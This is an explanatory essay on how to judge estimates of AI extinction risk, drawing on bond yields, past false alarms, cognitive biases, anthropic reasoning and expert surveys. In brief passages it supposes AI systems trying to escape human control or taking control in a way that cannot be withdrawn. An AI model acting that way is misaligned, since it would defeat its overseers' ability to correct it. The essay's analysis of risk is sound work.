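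Several economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even when investors are optimistic about AI. In a 2026 paper, Maresca argues that AI may enrich people who own shares while lowering the expected incomes of people who buy bonds. The bond buyers would then save more, which would push yields down. Ricardo Caballero argues that wealthy people save a larger share of what they have, so a boom that mostly benefits them increases the supply of savings.

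In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insurance against a US default, which is some evidence against this explanation. They don't claim to know which explanation is right. None of the three explanations requires investors to have changed their minds about extinction.

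### "Good" news, "bad" news and open models

Andrews and Farboodi call a release "good" news if it suggests that AI is progressing faster than expected, but that is bad news to someone who thinks AI will kill everyone. If most investors thought this, yields should have risen around the "good" releases, unless something else pushed them down by more.

Yields fell around "good" releases but didn't rise around "bad" ones, which is also puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't bad. Metaculus users raised their probability that human-level AI will arrive before 2040 by an average of 1.3 points around the "good" releases, but they also raised it by 0.5 points around the "bad" ones. This only weakly supports their explanation, because the probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly change after that. With only 13 "bad" releases, the study could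 also have missed a modest rise in yields. So the difference doesn't show that investors pay more attention to one kind of AI news than to the other.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied how bond yields changed after the release of 24 closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, yields on 30-year bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points. After an open release, they had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points, though the evidence for a rise was weaker. The average effect across all releases was close to zero.

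This makes the large cumulative effects in Andrews and Farboodi's model even less credible, because nearly all the AI models they analyzed were closed. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. The open models may explain part of the conflict, since Björkegren's estimates for closed models alone are in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's, though extremely imprecise.

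Yudkowsky has called releasing open models "just sheer catastrophe", so someone who shares that view could interpret the rise in yields as fear of extinction. An optimist could attribute it to open models spreading the benefits of AI more widely and raising growth. Björkegren raises a third possibility, that yields rise because open models lead more firms to borrow money and invest in AI.

### Why don't worried people bet on a crash?

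The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who warn of AI doom should make trades that would pay off if they were right. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he listed ten common excuses he considers mistaken, including "I don't know how to short the market" and "what do I need money for?" He added that market prices offer "zero support" for predictions of doom.

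Cowen repeated the challenge in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), this time suggesting spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if prices fall sharply. He was responding to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers had argued that betting on a crash would be a terrible idea if AI caused a boom, and pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include a period of visible catastrophe, when people could cash in their options well before the end.

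The value of this trade depends on how soon the buyer expects doom. Suppose a one-year option costs $100 and pays $5,000 in a crash, and that ordinary crashes happen in 1.5% of years. The option then pays $75 on average, leaving the seller an average profit of $25. Now suppose the buyer sees a 20% chance of extinction over the next 20 years, or about 1.1% a year. If half of those extinctions would follow a crash that left time to collect, the average payout rises to about $103. The buyer would barely break even, and might have only a few months to use the winnings.

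But someone who gives extinction a 50% chance within five years assumes a risk of about 13% a year. On the same assumptions, the option would pay back about $400 on average. Cowen's challenge is therefore much harder to answer for people who are confident that doom is near. They could still reply that AI will probably keep share prices high until the end, which would make the assumed half far too high.

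People worried about AI also have a theoretical reason to keep their shares. Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts part of an essay from the blog Model Thinking, in which an investor divides money between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. A higher chance of doom makes the investor spend more now but doesn't change the best mix of investments. This makes sense because extinction would make cash and bonds as worthless as shares. But average returns and risk stay constant in the model, which rules out the crash Cowen has in mind.

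Many people worried about AI catastrophe have bet on AI's success. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the investment advice he has heard from them is mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares. They think AI will be extremely powerful and might cause extinction. Only its power matters much for investing, so for an investor the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

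Cowen doesn't accept ordinary shareholdings as evidence of belief, because shares usually earn a normal return even if the owner is wrong about AI. His objection is weaker against another trade Yglesias mentions: some worried people recommend options that pay out only if the stock market rises a lot, and buyers lose everything they paid if it doesn't. But these trades show only that people believe AI will be powerful, not whether they expect it to kill everyone.

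Betting on AI's success is risky too, because an investor can be right about where AI is heading and still run out of money before the bet pays off. Cowen reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a sceptic could pay a worried person up front. For example, the sceptic might hand over $100 now in return for $200 in ten years if everyone is still alive. That is a loan at about 7% a year, and the worried person may be able to borrow more cheaply from a bank. People's borrowing and saving are therefore better evidence of whether they expect extinction than their bets against shares. Even this evidence is imperfect, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance still needs a pension in the other 90% of cases.

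### How much extinction risk could bond yields hide?

The formula shows which beliefs would be detectable in interest rates. The table uses the earlier assumptions, under which the real rate would be 3% with no risk of extinction, and spreads the risk evenly over the period.

| Chance of extinction | Annual risk | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% within 30 years | 0.03% | 3.03% |
| 10% within 30 years | 0.35% | 3.35% |
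| 50% within 30 years | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% within 10 years | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.7% | 9.7% |

Björkegren puts the average yield on long-term US government bonds at around 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, before subtracting inflation. Investors who gave extinction a 50% chance within ten years should have demanded far more. So most of the money in the bond market didn't belong to people who held this belief and acted on it.

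But a 1% chance and a 10% chance of catastrophe over 30 years differ by only about a third of a percentage point a year. Economists don't know impatience, risk aversion or expected growth precisely enough to detect a difference that small. If a campaigner says the risk is 10% and a critic says 1%, economists can't tell from bond yields which figure is closer to what investors believe.

Investors may also be wrong. In *What the markets really think about AI* (The Japan Times, 2025), Andrews and Farboodi argue that investors' views are worth studying because they have "skin in the game". This is a good reason to trust investors about next year's inflation, but a weaker one to trust them about extinction. A fund manager who bets on extinction could lose their job if it doesn't happen, and wouldn't be alive to profit if it did. Investors therefore have little to gain from studying the risk, and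 prices may reflect their neglect of it more than their judgment.

Bond investors and forecasters have very different expectations about AI. In early 2023, Chow and colleagues inferred from low interest rates that investors didn't expect transformative AI for at least 30 years. By that autumn, Metaculus users put the probability of human-level AI before 2040 at more than 95%. Both groups could be right if human-level AI doesn't lead to extinction or extremely fast growth. Otherwise, one group is badly wrong, and we can't tell which from interest rates alone.

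Prices are more useful for judging claims of economic collapse, such as the slump in Citrini's memo, because people would still be alive to collect their winnings. The prices of S&P 500 options can indicate how likely investors think a 38% fall is by a particular date. This estimate would probably be too high, because people pay extra for insurance against a crash, and it would include crashes unrelated to AI. It would therefore be a rough upper limit on the probability investors assign to a crash like the one Citrini describes.

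## How often are alarms false, and how often are real dangers missed?

We can't use market prices to distinguish a 1% risk of extinction from a 10% risk, but the record of earlier warnings might help. If most of those warnings were false, that would be some reason to discount warnings about AI. But nobody has a reliable count. People who compile lists of past alarms often want to show that society worries too much or too little, and they choose their examples accordingly.

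### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had regulated a health or environmental hazard that turned out not to exist. Their review is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). An earlier volume, from 2001, covered only dangers that governments failed to act on. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

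Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few works criticising such alarms. Only four met both of their criteria, which were that regulators had acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist.

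| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about a crop disease that led the US government to have farmers plant extra corn in 1971, cancer in humans from the sweetener saccharin, and harm from eating irradiated food.

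Hansen and Tickner's review can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. They examined 88 alleged false alarms and upheld four of the allegations, but the share of all alarms that were false could be very different. They also had no matching count of missed dangers, because the 2001 volume only collected examples.

Their standards of proof also make false alarms hard to find. A risk counts as real if there is a hazard and someone or something is exposed to it, even if the harm is small. Calling it a false alarm requires good evidence that it is harmless, which scientists rarely have. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

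The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that even nonexistent risks could qualify as "real" under Hansen et al.'s criteria, for example when regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions were taken as true values or uncertain statistical associations as proof of cause. Love Canal is on the list of real risks, although later studies found no general rise in cancer among its residents.

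The size of a risk matters as much for calibration as whether it exists. Acid rain counts as a real danger because it damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, but most forests there showed no known harm. Someone who expected it to destroy most American forests would still have been badly wrong.

The review also excludes false alarms that regulators ignored. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. Health agencies kept recommending it, so the review doesn't count the case as a regulatory false alarm, although it is one of the clearest false alarms on the list for anyone studying what the public believes.

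If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to 17%. If all the uncertain alarms were false too, it would rise to 53%. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, but the range is too wide for the review to provide a base rate, even for the kinds of hazard it covers.

### A false alarm that may have been a good decision

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to Hansen and Tickner, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. Some scientists also thought such epidemics came every 11 years. The last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in 1977.

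President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people.

The 1968 epidemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Under the smoke-detector rule, spending $135 million to prevent a $3.9 billion loss is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above about 3.5%, or 7% if the vaccine prevents only half of it. Officials had good reason to think the risk was higher. The calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, but Hansen and Tickner also think the decision wasn't obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

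Officials could still have handled the uncertainty better. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. Other officials thought distributing it would then take too long, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. Officials also kept to the plan after a British test in which only four of six volunteers developed minor symptoms.

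### Famous failures in both directions

Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book "The Population Bomb" predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Terrible famines did occur, but none on that scale, and the world's population has more than doubled since the book appeared. Ehrlich's defenders can't easily argue that the warning averted the disaster, because the book said it was already too late to prevent a large rise in the death rate. Also, long before 1968, plant breeders had started developing the high-yield wheat that helped feed Asia.

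People have also underestimated real dangers. A British factory inspector warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In the first weeks of 2020, many commentators in Europe and the United States said that flu was a greater danger than the new coronavirus. Flu had killed far more people there by then, but death counts were a poor guide to the danger from a new virus that was spreading quickly.

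These cases are famous because the errors were large, so they don't show how common such errors are. A critic of doom claims will mention Ehrlich and a campaigner will mention asbestos, so someone who hears only one of them gets filtered evidence. Missed dangers can also take much longer to discover than false alarms. Asbestos often causes disease decades after a person breathes it in, so a list of recent mistakes tends to leave out dangers that people are still missing.

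Hindsight makes ignored warnings look more obvious than they were. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes an experiment, based on a legal case, in which participants judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Among those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 24% thought it should have, compared with 57% of those who also knew that the flood had happened. Telling people to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference.

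### When a warning prevents the disaster

Many old computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so programmers warned that on 1 January 2000 these machines would treat the date as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. This could be because the repairs worked or because the danger had been exaggerated.

Suppose someone gave the warning a 50% chance of being right and thought that, if it was right, repairs had a 90% chance of preventing a disaster. A quiet New Year should lower their 50% only to about 47%. If nobody had repaired anything, a quiet New Year should lower it to zero.

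Countries such as Italy and Russia did much less than the United States to prepare for the Y2K bug and also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries may have relied less on old computers, and they benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already corrected.

Scientists were able to confirm the danger to the ozone layer before it became a catastrophe. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and later measurements showed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the layer is slowly recovering. Yet ozone depletion is one of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed,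 and they classify it as a real risk.

Successful prevention makes the record of warnings look worse than it is. Suppose 50 out of 100 warnings are correct and people prevent 35 of those 50 disasters. Only 15 disasters happen, so an observer who looks just at outcomes will call 85 warnings false. Yudkowsky quotes the essayist Nassim Taleb on why people who prevent disasters get little credit: "History books do not account for heroic preventive measures."

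The same problem could arise with AI. If companies spend heavily on safety and no catastrophe has happened by 2050, some people will say the spending worked and others will say it was a waste. Measurements taken in the meantime, like those of chlorine over Antarctica, would help settle who is right. For AI, these might be tests of whether systems without a particular safeguard try to escape human control.

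### Why people underrate disasters without precedent

Yudkowsky's chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks is the classic account of why people might underestimate the risk of extinction. He worked at an institute concerned with the dangers of AI, so he was not neutral in the debate, but most of his evidence comes from psychologists who were studying other things.

People find it hard to imagine a disaster larger than any they remember. Many who live on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and they seem to prepare for nothing worse than the worst recent flood. Dams can make this worse by preventing small floods, so that people feel safe and build on the plain. A rare large flood can then do so much damage that average yearly losses rise. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the likelihood of human extinction because no one has experienced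 it.

People are also insensitive to the number of victims. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water only quadrupled what people would pay to remove it. This *scope neglect* could lead people to do far too little about extinction. But it affects how much they care about the loss rather than how likely they think it is, so it can't show that they underestimate the probability.

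Other people's calm can make a person less likely to report a possible danger. In a famous experiment, smoke came into a room. When participants were alone, 75% left to report it. When each participant was with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% did. As in a cascade of dismissal, people take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, even if everyone is only trying to look composed. A person who thinks AI can't be very dangerous because so few people are panicking may be making the same mistake.

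Several of the biases in the chapter push estimates upward instead. People overestimate rare causes of death, and one study found that their errors correlated strongly with selective reporting of deaths in two newspapers (0.85 and 0.89). This is some of the most direct evidence that distorted estimates accompany uneven coverage, although it concerns actual deaths.

Added detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. In the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher chance that this would happen *and* that Russia would invade Poland. A vivid scenario of AI takeover, or of economic collapse like Citrini's, could mislead readers in the same way. Yudkowsky complains that journalists mention the Terminator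 films as if they were evidence about AI.

Detailed reassurance can make a danger seem less likely than it is. If safety depends on seven independent safeguards that each have a 90% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is only 48%, but people tend to guess higher. This bias could lead people to underestimate the risk from AI if any one failure would be enough for catastrophe, but to overestimate it if several things would have to go wrong together. Much of the disagreement about AI extinction is about which description is right, and psychological research can't settle that.

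We also can't add up the biases to see whether, on balance, they make people overestimate or underestimate the risk. Yudkowsky notes that there was no experimental research specifically on the psychology of existential risk, and warns that people who learn about biases often use that knowledge only against their opponents. He also admits he once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, a prediction he later called "complete gibberish" because he had no basis for such a precise range.

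### Who benefits from reassurance

Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited respected scientists, media experts and politicians to cast doubt on possible hazards from their products, whether or not the hazards were real. They suggest this may partly explain why critics have called so many real risks false alarms. Companies also often assess their own technology or pay others to do it, and assessors tend to assume that any risk they haven't identified is zero.

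Regulators have reasons to stay quiet too. If an agency acknowledges a danger, the public will expect it to act and may ask why it didn't act sooner. If it does act, the industry may accuse it of "creating hysteria". Like the worried employees who kept quiet until they had left AI companies, officials can suffer for sounding alarmist even if they are right.

Scientific standards can have a similar effect. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, argues that avoiding false claims of an effect should take priority in pure science, where nobody's welfare is at stake. When people could get hurt, wrongly denying a danger may be worse. As with the smoke detector, this justifies acting before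 there is proof, but not stating a higher probability.

These pressures are less one-sided for AI than they were for asbestos, because the heads of several AI companies have warned of a catastrophe. Such warnings can also make a company's product seem more powerful.

### Do survivors see too few disasters?

People can't find human extinction in their historical record, because no one would be left to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes. The *anthropic shadow* is their name for the disasters that would have left no observers alive.

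Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, then 500 of 1,000 planets like ours would have the eruption. People would survive on 50 of those planets and on all 500 without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9%, would find an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%.

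If *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the true probability exceeds the one survivors would see by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

In the example, the factor is 5.5, and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that if an event would certainly kill everyone, we should have "no confidence" in estimates of its probability based on history. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the idea to failed predictions of doom, because only survivors can look back on them.

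Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors probably had fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their long survival is also evidence that the rate is low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so people with a long enough record can estimate the rate from it without correcting for their survival.

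In an invented example, a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods on 100,000 dangerous planets, and in one period out of 11 on 100,000 calmer ones. Each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life on its planet. After 11 periods, about 537 dangerous planets have had exactly one eruption, and life survives on about 54 of them. About 38,550 calmer planets have had exactly one, and life survives on about 3,855. So nearly 99% of the surviving populations that find one eruption in 11 periods live on calmer planets. That share is the same as it would be if the eruptions had killed no one, because they ended life on the same fraction of planets in both groups.

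Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who safely watches Earth's whole history. She would have seen a fatal eruption if there had been one, so she can treat Earth's survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about its volcanoes. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so the two should reach the same estimate.

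This depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. If we take it for granted that there are observers and ask only what else the record shows, survival no longer counts as evidence and the anthropic shadow biases estimates again. Thomas replies that we had to learn that life on Earth survived this long, so we should count it as evidence. That seems right to me, and *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the shadow doesn't bias estimates.

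Even if the shadow is real, we can't learn much about AI from it. Ćirković and colleagues mainly discuss asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and note that ancient history is generally a poor source of information about human-made dangers. *A Pin and a Balloon* connects natural and human-made dangers by suggesting that a natural catastrophe may be overdue and that a small human action could trigger it, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. Its main example is runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, we have little reason to think our planet is so unusually fragile.

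### Which past alarms resemble AI?

Most of the 88 alarms in Hansen and Tickner's review concerned chemicals, foods and medicines. Scientists could test these on animals or compare exposed and unexposed people, and governments could withdraw products that proved harmful. Nobody can compare worlds with and without superhuman AI, and people might be unable to withdraw a system that had taken control.

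Predictions of human extinction are closer in subject to AI doom claims, and all of them have failed so far. But the base rate depends on which predictions we include. A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next prediction comes true as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of earlier predictions and *k* is the number that came true. If we count only 20 serious warnings by scientists, the estimate is about 4.5%. If we add 980 religious prophecies and other failed predictions, it drops to 0.1%, although a failed prophecy about the year 1000 is almost no evidence about AI.

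Humanity's long survival doesn't help much either. It is good evidence that asteroids and supervolcanoes rarely cause extinction, because Earth has been exposed to both throughout human history. But humans have never lived alongside AI far more capable than they are, so their survival can't show how dangerous that would be.

Claims of economic collapse are easier to judge from the historical record because there have been many slumps. People have also predicted since the early 19th century that machines would cause permanent mass unemployment, but so far new jobs have eventually replaced the old ones. That is a good reason to doubt such predictions about AI, provided that people remain better than AI at enough of the new jobs.

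## Are experts' and forecasters' estimates of AI risk too high or too low?

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but that doesn't show they also underestimate the chance of AI killing everyone. Nobody can score estimates of that chance yet, and the estimates vary enormously depending on whom researchers ask and how they phrase the question.

### The main estimates

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 experts and *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The institute's summary with Rose Hadshar gives the results for AI. "Extinction" meant AI wiping out humanity or leaving fewer than 5,000 people. "Catastrophe" meant AI killing more than 10% of people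 within five years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. As of January 2026, the blog of AI Impacts, which ran the survey, listed no results from a newer edition.

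The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It reports answers that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute surveys regularly, gave in May and June 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

| Year | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
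| 2022 | 29 AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 12% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 5% |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

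The 2026 figures replace the older estimates of catastrophe risk but not those of extinction risk. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors, and in 2022 both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe.

The two 2026 figures also depend on how AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. A journalist who writes that "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" omits the condition that progress is rapid. An expert who accepts the panel's medians and gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and the slow one 80% would have an overall estimate of 3.6%.

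In 2026, experts gave no more than 10% even assuming rapid progress, while in 2022, experts gave 12% without that condition. These were different people, so the figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Yet the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters are also more likely than the public to expect AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive. If alarming news had made the public overestimate every danger from AI, its estimate for this smaller disaster should have been higher than the experts', but it was about half as high.

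### How the question changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave their estimate as "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

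Neither 1 in 30 million nor 2% looks like a considered belief. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at 0.0043%, so 1 in 30 million would make AI about 1,300 times less likely than natural causes to lead to extinction. People who answer 2% may just be picking a small number on a scale they think of as running from 1 to 100.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Researchers could find out by showing the same examples as percentages. In a discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the format changed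 experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%.

Definitions can have a similarly large effect. The 272 experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI* gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The expert panel, by contrast, gave AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance with slow progress and a 1% chance with rapid progress. Both results can be right, because the first study could count an outcome as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the panel's experts expect $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. A year of unusually high fraud losses might therefore count as a catastrophe in the first study.

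Reports of the 2023 survey can also differ because some give the median and others the mean. The median answer to its main extinction question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. If five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is about 16%. Writing that "the average AI researcher sees a 16% chance of extinction" would overstate the risk that four of these five researchers see.

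Another version of the question covered only extinction or loss of power caused by humans being unable to control AI. This outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader version. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But as a group they seem to have made the mistake Yudkowsky described, in which an added detail makes an event seem more likely.

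The same researchers were inconsistent about when AI would outperform people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but the chance for every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. If experts' dates for AI depend this much on wording, their estimates of extinction risk probably do too.

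### Who answers and who gets quoted

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about AI, so this probably raised the experts' median estimate of AI risk. A commenter on the institute's announcement wrote that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world this century.

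*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a more extreme sample, people who attended a Harvard talk about the book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". After the talk, the median estimate among 89 attendees was 70%. This is almost no evidence of what AI researchers or the public believe, because Soares co-wrote the book, the attendees had just heard his case, and the question was about what would happen if nobody impeded AI development.

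Experts who know little about AI safety may instead make the estimates too low. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with the field's main ideas were also the least concerned. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to study it, so the correlation can't show that learning about AI safety makes people more worried.

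News stories and essays often quote individuals' estimates instead of survey results. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two such estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, but the cited statement gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given estimates as high as 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the risk effectively zero.

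These numbers are far from the median of 5% in the 2023 survey. But between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

Quoting extremes from both sides can still leave readers with an estimate far above the researchers' median. Someone who averages Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's zero gets about 50%, ten times the median of 5%. The median is so close to zero that the most dismissive expert can be only five points below it, while the most worried can be more than 90 points above.

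Quotations could plausibly push the public's estimates up this way, but nobody seems to have measured it. A researcher could collect every personal estimate in a large sample of news articles and compare them with the answers to an anonymous survey from the same year that used the same definition and time limit. The year matters because AI has improved greatly since 2023, and researchers who said 5% then might give a different number now.

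### Forecasters were too slow about AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI on all four of the benchmarks it discusses. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%.

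Anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have gotten all four of these questions wrong, so the misses aren't independent. They also don't show general pessimism about technology, because participants were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change.

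Later forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

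The errors are smaller for some short-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for a very difficult mathematics test was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For a test of hacking skills, however, the median was 20 percentage points too low. In spring 2026, the expert panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. One of Anthropic's models had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

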